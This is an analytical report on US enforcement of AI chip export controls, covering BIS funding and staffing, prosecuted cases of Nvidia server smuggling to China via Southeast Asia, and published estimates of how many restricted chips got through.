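A CNAS paper claims that enforcement funding fell in real terms, but this is true only after 2023. Export Enforcement's budget rose 24%, well ahead of inflation, from $69.0 million in 2021 to $85.8 million in 2023. It then stayed at about $86 million for two years while costs rose. BIS estimated that it would need $93.5 million in 2025 to keep the same 247 enforcement posts, so the flat budget left it about 8% short.

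The defence-related part of enforcement spending fell from $58.5 million in 2023 to $54.7 million in 2024, even before inflation, but the branch's total budget hardly changed. Anyone who followed only the defence-related figure would have wrongly concluded that the total had been cut.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 posts were vacant, including 19 in enforcement and 18 in the supply-chain office. That 9% vacancy rate is too low to suggest that BIS had money it could not use, as it did for a time in 2023. Vacancy counts do not measure experience, however. Several senior career officials left BIS in 2025, and their replacements may need years to learn which buyers and trading routes to suspect.

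GAO's main criticism was that BIS did not know how many people it needed. The bureau last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022. The auditors found no mention of the plan in any budget request after 2017, and BIS could not explain what had happened to it because the people who had worked on it had left. Since then, BIS had decided each year what to request, and it gave GAO no analysis showing how it arrived at the numbers.

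In 2021, Commerce hired the consulting firm Deloitte to estimate the supply-chain office's workload and staffing, and the next budget request included 114 posts for that office. Nobody made a similar estimate for enforcement. Without one, BIS could not show a sceptical senator why it needed 226 more people rather than 50, though an estimate would not have guaranteed the money. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that it write a long-term plan.

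The other three recommendations concern licensing. Officials at the Departments of Defense and Energy told GAO that they struggled to see everything BIS knew about a foreign buyer. BIS keeps its background reports about buyers on a separate classified website, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers recommended denying a licence just to start the formal dispute process, because it would get them more information.

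Defense officials also identified seven licences where BIS, without consulting the agencies, had removed conditions they had agreed on. BIS acknowledged five of the cases and said the conditions in those repeated existing promises or did not apply to the sale. These problems could lead the government to approve a bad sale, but they matter less for smuggling because smugglers usually avoid applying for a licence.

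GAO also counted a record 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013, but the total covers every kind of controlled product. In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy of threatening to list uninspected companies, which persuaded the Chinese government to schedule more checks. BIS carried out 116 in China in 2023. In 2024 the worldwide total fell to just over 1,440, in 60 countries.

### Russia came first

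BIS does not budget separately for AI chips, so no one can calculate exactly how much it spent on stopping AI chip smuggling. But most of the money from its largest funding increases went to other purposes.

BIS's funding, including the Ukraine supplement, rose by $58 million between 2021 and 2023. The supply-chain office received $26 million of the increase, and BIS expected higher pay and prices to use up another $13.6 million. That left roughly $18 million for all new work on licensing and enforcement during the two years when the government imposed sweeping controls on Russia and then on chips for China.

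Congress acted quickly on the Ukraine supplement, providing the $22.1 million by March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion. The bureau could not legally use the money to create permanent posts, so it hired 57 people on temporary terms. It later moved 56 of them into permanent posts, 26 in enforcement and 30 in licensing. Enforcement gained 55 posts between 2022 and 2023, so the 26 people hired because of Ukraine could have filled nearly half of them. Some may have worked on China later, since an agent in a permanent post can take any kind of case. The bureau received no such supplement for enforcing the chip rule.

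The results BIS reported for fiscal year 2023 also emphasize enforcement related to Russia. Since the invasion of Ukraine, its staff had contacted more than 865 American companies and held more than 525 shipments, worth over $284 million. They had brought cases against a Russian oligarch and an oil company, and helped the Justice Department obtain warrants to seize four aircraft.

BIS also counted a record 67 criminal convictions. Its examples included electronics and machine tools for Russia, aircraft parts for Iran, firearms for various countries, and chipmaking chemicals for a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. None involved AI chips. Investigations take years, so few cases under a rule from October 2022 could have reached a conviction by September 2023. The list is therefore better evidence of agents' earlier work than of the work they chose after the rule took effect.

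Giving Russia priority was reasonable in 2022, when Russian forces were using American components in weapons against Ukraine. But because of that priority, much of the bureau's growth after 2021 would have happened without the chip rule, so the growth is weak evidence of how seriously the government took AI.

### Old computers and a few people abroad

BIS was short of agents, and it also had trouble with the data that might have made up for the shortage. In 2022 it told Congress that even its public website ran on an "unsupported legacy platform". It handles licence applications on an unclassified system, while the other agencies review them on a classified one that the Defense Department owns. BIS could not simply pass a classified document between the two.

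The White House requested about $6 million for data management in 2024, then $3.5 million for modernising systems and $4 million for analytical tools in 2025. Congress funded neither year's increase. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the tools could include more than 450 automatic alerts, one of which might warn analysts when shipments of AI chips to a suspicious transit country suddenly rose. That is a basic way to spot diversion, but in March 2024, 17 months after the chip rule, BIS was still asking for the money to set it up.

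The bureau's presence abroad grew for reasons that had little to do with AI. It had export control officers in seven foreign locations early in 2022 and in nine by 2024, along with an analyst in Canada. BIS opened the two new posts, in Finland and Taiwan, with the Ukraine money, to look for goods on their way to Russia, but it later justified the Taiwan post by the need to watch the chip factories there. In the 2025 request, the White House sought no more officers for Southeast Asia but two more for Central and South America, where BIS was worried about gun trafficking and goods bound for Russia, China and Iran.

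By mid-2025, BIS had 12 officers abroad to cover all the products it controlled. It called this "far too few" and requested 18 more. Its agents in the United States could also make short trips abroad to carry out checks. A year later, Kessler said that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas and that he wanted 65. He may have been counting analysts as well as officers in the 25.

The 12 officers worked from ten cities, five of them in East, South or Southeast Asia: Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore and Taipei. Singapore was the only one in Southeast Asia, so the staff there were the closest BIS had to buyers in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia. If each city had at least one officer, Singapore had at most three.

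## How did Nvidia chips reach China through Southeast Asia?

Most diversions that investigators have documented began with a sale that looked legal. Smugglers used the licensing gap in Southeast Asia by having a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand place the order.

In a typical case, a customer in China pays a broker, who finds or sets up a front company abroad. The front company orders servers, which are computers that usually hold eight AI chips each, from a manufacturer or distributor and signs a statement that it will use them itself. The seller ships the servers to Southeast Asia, where workers repack them and send them on to China. American law requires a licence for the shipment to China, but nobody applies for one. The shipment to Southeast Asia needs no licence, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives no application that would prompt it to check the buyer in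 advance.

The smuggling methods are simple. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), compiles press interviews with Chinese chip sellers. Most of the sellers said they used several distributors and overseas shell companies, and disguised shipments, for example by labelling them as tea or toys. Smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and in 2024 they arrived within weeks.

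Smugglers can also combine methods. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides the route into buying the chips, getting them past customs, leaving port, and moving them through a third country. It identifies 11 tactics across these stages and argues that people underestimate smuggling because they consider each tactic separately. A false end user, a false label and a stop in Malaysia each hide something different, so an inspector who detects one may still miss the others.

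### Who could see what

Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, distributors and large cloud companies. It knows those customers and can ask them who the final user will be. But Nvidia has repeatedly said it cannot see where hardware goes after it leaves authorised channels, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

The server maker knows more about the buyer. It has the order, the delivery address and the signed statement about the end user, and it can send auditors to the buyer's warehouse, but it also earns money from the sale. If the buyer is an American reseller, the server maker sees only a domestic sale and may never learn that a foreign customer exists. The reseller knows the customer, but it is often a small firm with few people to check buyers, and in several cases prosecutors accused its owner of taking part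 in the smuggling.

American customs officers see an export declaration that describes the goods and gives their destination. A truthful declaration for servers going to Kuala Lumpur gives them no reason to stop the shipment, and they can discover a false declaration only by opening the box. Customs officers in Southeast Asia could see goods arrive and leave, but their governments had not banned the trade.

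BIS can ask any of these companies for information, but it has to know which ones to ask. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS require companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip, which would give it a record of each chip's movements. No such requirement existed at the time. BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing also limited what BIS could investigate inside China.

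Detecting a diversion therefore meant combining records that different companies and governments held. Someone would have to match the serial numbers on a manufacturer's invoice with the servers in a foreign warehouse, and then with whatever left that country's ports. According to Grunewald and Fist, companies had little legal incentive to do this for BIS, which could fine them without proving intent but was reluctant to do so. They conclude that companies did the minimum checking needed to stay out of legal trouble.

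### The cases and their dates

The table covers the main cases in which prosecutors have brought charges. Most of the amounts are allegations.

| Case | Conduct | Amount | Route | First charges or plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | 2023–2024 | $390 million of servers | Singapore to Malaysia, final destination uncertain | February 2025 |
| Hao Global | October 2024–May 2025 | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Plea in October 2025 |
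| Tampa | September 2023–November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two more shipments stopped | United States to China through Malaysia and Thailand | November 2025 |
| Failed Thai orders | May 2023–April 2024 | $170 million for the first order, never completed | Planned through Thailand | March 2026 |
| Supermicro | October 2023–December 2025 | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | United States to Taiwan, Southeast Asia and China | March 2026 |
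| EarthMade | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million of servers | United States to China through Malaysia and Singapore | September 2026 |

In the American cases, charges or a plea came between about five months and two years after the last known shipment or order. Investigators may have known much earlier, since they usually keep a case secret while they gather evidence. But the delay meant that there was little public record of the smuggling while much of it was going on. When David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, doubted in June 2025 that large-scale smuggling was happening, American prosecutors had not announced any of the cases in the table. They later said that smugglers had sent half a billion dollars' worth of servers to China weeks before he spoke.

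Journalists found some of the trade first. In 2024 The Information reported that a broker had sent a Chinese customer a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100s through Malaysia, which is $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The report relies on interviews with people in the trade, so it is weaker evidence than a guilty plea. Grunewald and Fist cite this order and another, reportedly worth $103 million, as signs that smugglers had moved from tens of chips at a time in 2023 to hundreds or thousands.

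The first large criminal case came from Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. He put their value at about $390 million and said the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip. The authorities did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination, so the $390 million may include servers that never reached China.

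### A seller that caught one scheme and missed another

Two American cases involve orders to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer of AI servers. The company's checks helped stop the sale in one case, but prosecutors say people inside the company helped smugglers get past those checks in the other.

One failed scheme began in May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, allegedly planned to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. In October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20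 million towards the order.

With a compliance review approaching, English asked the seller by email to add Zheng and Kelly to the discussion. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chipmaker tried to confirm that the Thai buyer was the real user but could not, and the sale did not go through. English allegedly tried again in April, with a second Thai company and an order for another 500 servers, and failed again.

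Nvidia and Supermicro reported the attempts to law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, almost two years after the second order. The charges are allegations, but investigators obtained unusually direct messages. In one, Zheng told Kelly to leave China out of a sales pitch because mentioning it would draw the government's attention.

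The case is good evidence that a seller can cheaply stop a large diversion by asking who the buyer is and reading the answers carefully. But these buyers made basic mistakes and had no help from inside the company.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a much larger alleged operation. The accused are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023, the month of the first failed Thai order.

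Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company how many servers to order. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the company elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly wrote false records to convince Supermicro's compliance staff that the company was keeping the servers.

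The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not claim that all of them went to China. Their most specific allegation is that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The total diverted was probably higher, since that figure covers only those weeks and only servers assembled in the United States.

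The authorities have not named the company. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that it was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba (*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. American authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing.

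If the identification is right, the intermediary was involved in real AI projects. OBON had announced a small data centre in Bangkok and helped create Siam AI, which became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in Thailand. Siam AI says it is a separate company and had no part in any smuggling. A buyer with a real AI project is harder to screen out than a shell company, because some of its orders may be genuine.

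Supermicro had several warnings. Its sales to the intermediary rose rapidly, reaching nearly $100 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024, which led it to audit the buyer and pause shipments that October. Trade records show that OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply at about the same time, then recovered in 2025 and rose sharply in April and May. Supermicro's compliance staff paused shipments again that April but soon lifted the hold. At one point, the intermediary was the company's eleventh most profitable customer.

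The timing of the spring surge suggests that the buyers were trying to beat a deadline. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped before it took effect, would have required permits for chip sales to Thailand from mid-May 2025. The $510 million in alleged diversions took place in the last weeks before that date. BIS had wanted to prevent this kind of stockpiling in 2022 by acting without delay.

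In August 2025 Supermicro sent auditors to inspect the servers. Prosecutors say most of them had already gone to China, so the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The intermediary also paid for entertainment for one of the auditors. Several days later, BIS asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to the company. That was about 22 months after the scheme allegedly began and three months after the surge.

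A Commerce Department officer went to inspect the servers in December 2025. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto dummy servers and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun also made false statements to the officer.

The dummies weaken Sacks's argument that servers are so large that an inspector could easily check whether they were still in place. An inspector can count machines and read serial numbers without learning whether the machines work. Finding out would require switching some on and checking the chips inside, which takes more time and technical skill than walking through a warehouse.

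Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027. His plea makes it much harder to deny that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel reports that his trial will start in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

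Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told stakeholders that the individuals had deceived the company too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The prosecutors' account partly supports him, since the false records and dummy servers were meant in part to fool Supermicro's compliance staff. But those staff twice stopped shipments to a customer they had reason to doubt, and the company resumed them both times.

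### Front companies inside the United States

In three other cases, the alleged smugglers used companies in Florida, Texas and California. These companies hid the foreign buyer from the original seller, and the alleged smugglers handled the export themselves.

The front company in the Tampa case was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned it. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. That company was licensed to distribute Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported, so the order could pass through an approved sales channel before it reached Janford.

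Prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China. The arrests came in November 2025, ten months after the last completed shipment. Homeland Security Investigations, the Pentagon's criminal investigators and BIS worked on the case together.

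Four hundred A100s are far too few to train a leading model, and Nvidia had sold that chip since 2020. The interrupted shipments are more worrying because the group had moved on to much better chips. They also show that investigators can sometimes act before the goods are gone.

Hao Global, in Texas, handled far more chips. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, three years after the chip rule. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million came from China to help pay for them. The guilty pleas make this one of the best-documented cases, but the $160 million includes attempted exports, so the value of the chips that reached China may be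 lower.

The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and lied on the shipping documents. A prosecutor described Hao Global as a shell company with almost no assets. A supplier could have asked how such a firm planned to pay for, house and power $160 million worth of chips. BIS investigators wrote affidavits in the case, according to CyberScoop, and the bureau's Dallas office investigated it with Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI.

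The same investigation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Their alleged partners told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where no licence was needed. Workers at American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it back. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the investigation.

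Prosecutors in these cases described exports to China and Hong Kong but did not identify a stop in Southeast Asia. Controls on sales to Malaysia and Thailand would therefore not have been enough to stop this network. It depended on false descriptions of goods leaving American warehouses, and American officers had the power to inspect those goods.

In the most recent large case, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in the City of Industry, California, on October 1, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment. Prosecutors allege that he bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that named acceptable users and destinations.

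Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have little use for AI servers of their own, so payments of that size should have raised the question of who the real customer was. EarthMade's bank could see the payments, but the server manufacturer probably could not, since it was selling to a business in California.

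In one deal, Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, which were to travel to Kuala Lumpur from Los Angeles. One of his alleged partners afterwards told an official in Malaysia that a Chinese buyer had received them, but the public account does not connect that conversation with the start of the American investigation. The charges, which remain allegations, came nearly two years after the last of the payments from the shipping companies.

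### Megaspeed and the difference between renting and smuggling

Chinese companies can use chips without bringing them into China by renting computing time in foreign data centres over the internet, which Bloomberg notes is generally legal under American rules. This makes some large buyers in Southeast Asia hard to judge, because Chinese customers and business ties do not by themselves show that anyone smuggled chips.

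Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is the most prominent example. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology. The Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the controls, and the Singapore police were also looking into the company. Nvidia said it had made its own inquiries and found no sign that chips had been diverted.

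An investigation is much weaker evidence than an indictment, so Megaspeed's purchases should not be counted as smuggled goods. To prove diversion, investigators would need to show that chips had left the data centres where they belonged. They could also ask who ultimately controlled Megaspeed, since renting out chips would not excuse a buyer that had hidden a Chinese parent.

Nvidia customers other than Megaspeed also attracted attention. Bloomberg wrote in May 2026 that two official Nvidia partners headquartered in Singapore, which it did not name, had drawn government scrutiny over alleged trade violations. The Chinese parent of a third partner had disclosed to the authorities in Beijing that it had bought Supermicro servers containing banned Nvidia chips. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that by October 2026 American officials were pointing to gaps in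 Nvidia's checks on its customers. Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had led to prosecutions, and cited the failed Thai orders.

### What Southeast Asian governments did

Singapore's government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it will not let companies use Singapore to deceive their suppliers. Prosecutors therefore charged the three men with fraud, alleging that they lied to Dell and Supermicro about the end user, which would be a crime in Singapore whatever American law required. This approach lets Singapore act against a front company that signs a false certificate, but it would not help if a supplier knew where the servers were going and sold them anyway.

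In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit and had to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. Malaysian officials could now stop a shipment to China for breaking Malaysian law. The rule came too late for most of the conduct in the cases above, and it depends on honest declarations. Smugglers who label servers as toys will not apply for a permit, so Malaysia also needs officers to physically inspect cargo.

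A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg on the allegations about OBON. The United States had planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand three times, including a draft rule aimed at smuggling, but had not put any into effect by May 2026. Later that year the Commerce Department said it would require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five countries, with an exception for American-headquartered companies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

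## How many restricted chips got through?

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reached China. The main estimates for 2024 centre on 140,000 to 170,000 chips, but the researchers acknowledge that the true number could be several times lower or higher. Adding up the criminal cases would not give a reliable total, because prosecutors' figures include servers that may never have reached China and omit any smuggling that investigators missed.

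Grunewald and Fist considered three groups that might count the smuggled chips, and each lacks the motive or the means. Chip companies have little legal reason to look for them, and BIS has few people to do it. Independent researchers did trace American chips in Russian weapons, but only because Ukrainian soldiers had collected the hardware. Nobody in China has a similar reason to open servers and publish the serial numbers, and anyone who tried would risk retaliation from the state. American intelligence agencies may know more, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* only expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

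### The 2023 forecast

The two researchers first made a forecast in October 2023, for CNAS. They guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. They expected thousands to tens of thousands a year if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort, with an even chance of more than 12,500 in 2024. They assumed, correctly, that BIS funding would stay roughly the same. Their simulations gave anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, and they warned that many inputs were their own judgements.

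A concerted smuggling effort seems to have begun within months of October 2023, when BIS banned the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that month. Industry sources told him that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. Journalists then reported single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Together these come to 9,200 chips, about three-quarters of the forecast's midpoint of 12,500 for a whole year.

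### How the estimate of 140,000 works

In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how many chips smugglers moved in 2024. They divided smuggling into two routes, broke each route into a few factors, and gave each factor a range of values. A computer then picked a random value from every range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results is the estimate.

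The first route runs through small sellers in China, who get their chips from shell companies abroad. The total is the number of sellers times the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and confirmed 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist thought the true number could be half or double that, so they used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

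The second route runs through real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, which buy chips for their data centres and send some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed that one to ten companies were doing this, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying these ranges together gives 4,000 to 990,000 diverted chips a year.

They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route, a 20% chance that smugglers used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The combined estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000, meaning the true number was equally likely to be above or below that figure.

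A rough calculation for the first route shows which factor matters most. The geometric mean of each range's endpoints is about 75 for sellers and 130 for chips a month.

| Assumption | Sellers | Chips per seller per month | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 75 | 130 | 117,000 |
| Half as many sellers | 38 | 130 | 59,000 |
| Twice as many sellers | 150 | 130 | 234,000 |
| Lowest sales | 75 | 17 | 15,000 |
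| Highest sales | 75 | 1,000 | 900,000 |

The total is the number of sellers multiplied by the number of chips a typical seller moves. The high estimate for sellers is four times the low one, while the high estimate for chips per seller is almost 60 times the low one. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from chips per seller, which is also harder for a journalist to find out.

Grunewald and Fist's range for sales is open to challenge. Their own tally of press reports gives an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, or 17 a month. That is the bottom of their range and implies a total of only 15,000 chips. They went higher because a few sellers handled far larger orders, which raise the true average. This is a good reason, since the three large deals alone would make up about 60% of a 15,000-chip market. It supports a figure well above 17 a month, but it doesn't show that 130 is more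 accurate than 60 or 300.

Grunewald and Fist also acknowledge that they looked for ways smuggling could succeed rather than fail, and so probably underestimated the difficulties. They were arguing for stronger enforcement and a bigger BIS budget, which a high estimate supports. On the other hand, they thought the cloud-company route was probably not in use. The alleged Supermicro scheme has since made that route look more plausible, though more clearly for 2025 than for 2024.

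### Online listings and China's computing power

As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one of the sites, the forum Baidu Tieba, said how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, which the paper reports as an implied stock of around 100,000.

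That number is weak evidence of how many chips got through. Most sellers didn't state their stock, those who did had a reason to exaggerate, and two sellers could advertise the same servers. Grunewald and Fist say that some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods. The largest deals probably never appeared online. The listings are better evidence that a buyer in China could easily find someone offering restricted chips.

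The paper also estimates the smuggled chips' share of the computing power China acquired in 2024. Its median estimates are 10% of the capacity for training models (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the capacity for running them (range 1% to 30%). The training share is higher because the legally sold H20 added less to training capacity than to capacity for running models. Both shares also depend on estimates of legal and domestic supply, including an uncertain number of Huawei processors with dies made by TSMC.

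### Estimates for 2025

Smugglers had more reason to sell to China after April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20. Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) reprints a Financial Times investigation into the following three months, which found sellers openly advertising H100s, H200s and the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One distributor told the paper that the trade was "like a seafood market" and that there was no shortage.

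The most detailed estimate for the whole period comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This unit counts each chip by its processing speed relative to an H100, so an A100 counts as about a third and a B200 as more than two. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is about 466,000.

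Epoch AI estimated the same total in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 157,000 chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains. The researchers lowered this number for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undetected smuggling. The second starts with the black market in China and multiplies the number of sellers by average sales per seller, as Grunewald and Fist did. The researchers averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first.

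The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose allegations covering 150,000 H100-equivalents are true. If they represent half of all smuggling, the total is 300,000. If they represent a quarter, which is close to Epoch AI's central assumption, the total is 600,000, and if they represent a tenth, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

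Two cases, Supermicro (about 80,000) and Megaspeed (50,000), account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 alleged chips. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, because prosecutors wrote in the indictment that "most" of the intermediary's orders went there. Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in late 2025 and could find only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported.

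The Megaspeed figure has become more doubtful since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of these chips went to China, so removing them would lower its estimate but not overturn it.

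The table gives the estimates in actual chips. The ranges are Epoch AI's, and each has a 90% chance of containing the true number if Epoch AI's assumptions are right.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
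| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used their ranges for sellers and sales. If the press reports from 2024 exaggerated how much a typical seller sold, all three estimates are too high. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips, but it repeats an existing estimate and so is not further confirmation.

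Epoch AI has also raised its estimate for 2024. Its earlier article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* said that smugglers had probably moved tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips that year. Epoch AI's later median estimate is 169,000.

The Financial Times report is a partial check on the figure for 2025. The newspaper put sales over the three months at more than $1 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips. At that pace, smugglers would have sold about 96,000 chips in a year, roughly a third of Epoch AI's median and slightly below the bottom of its range. The newspaper could count only the sales it learned about, so the true total was probably higher. But demand was unusually strong in those months, which makes them a poor guide to the rest of the year.

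Adding the $1 billion to the amounts in the criminal cases would risk counting the same servers twice. The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025, and the Financial Times saw Supermicro equipment for sale there in the same period. Nobody outside the investigations can tell how much the two sums overlap. Epoch AI partly avoids this problem by averaging its estimates of chips leaving the supply chain and chips on sale in China instead of adding them.

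### Evidence from trade records

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on press interviews or indictments. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so an importer there can declare the servers truthfully even if the exporter in Malaysia hid them.

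The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 64,000 chips at $50,000 each, the price in the H100 order that The Information reported in 2024. At roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, it would equal about 100,000. Both estimates leave out other routes into China, but they may also be too high, because not every server contains AI chips and two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit. The data give good reason to think smuggling reached tens of thousands of chips, but they cannot give an exact total.

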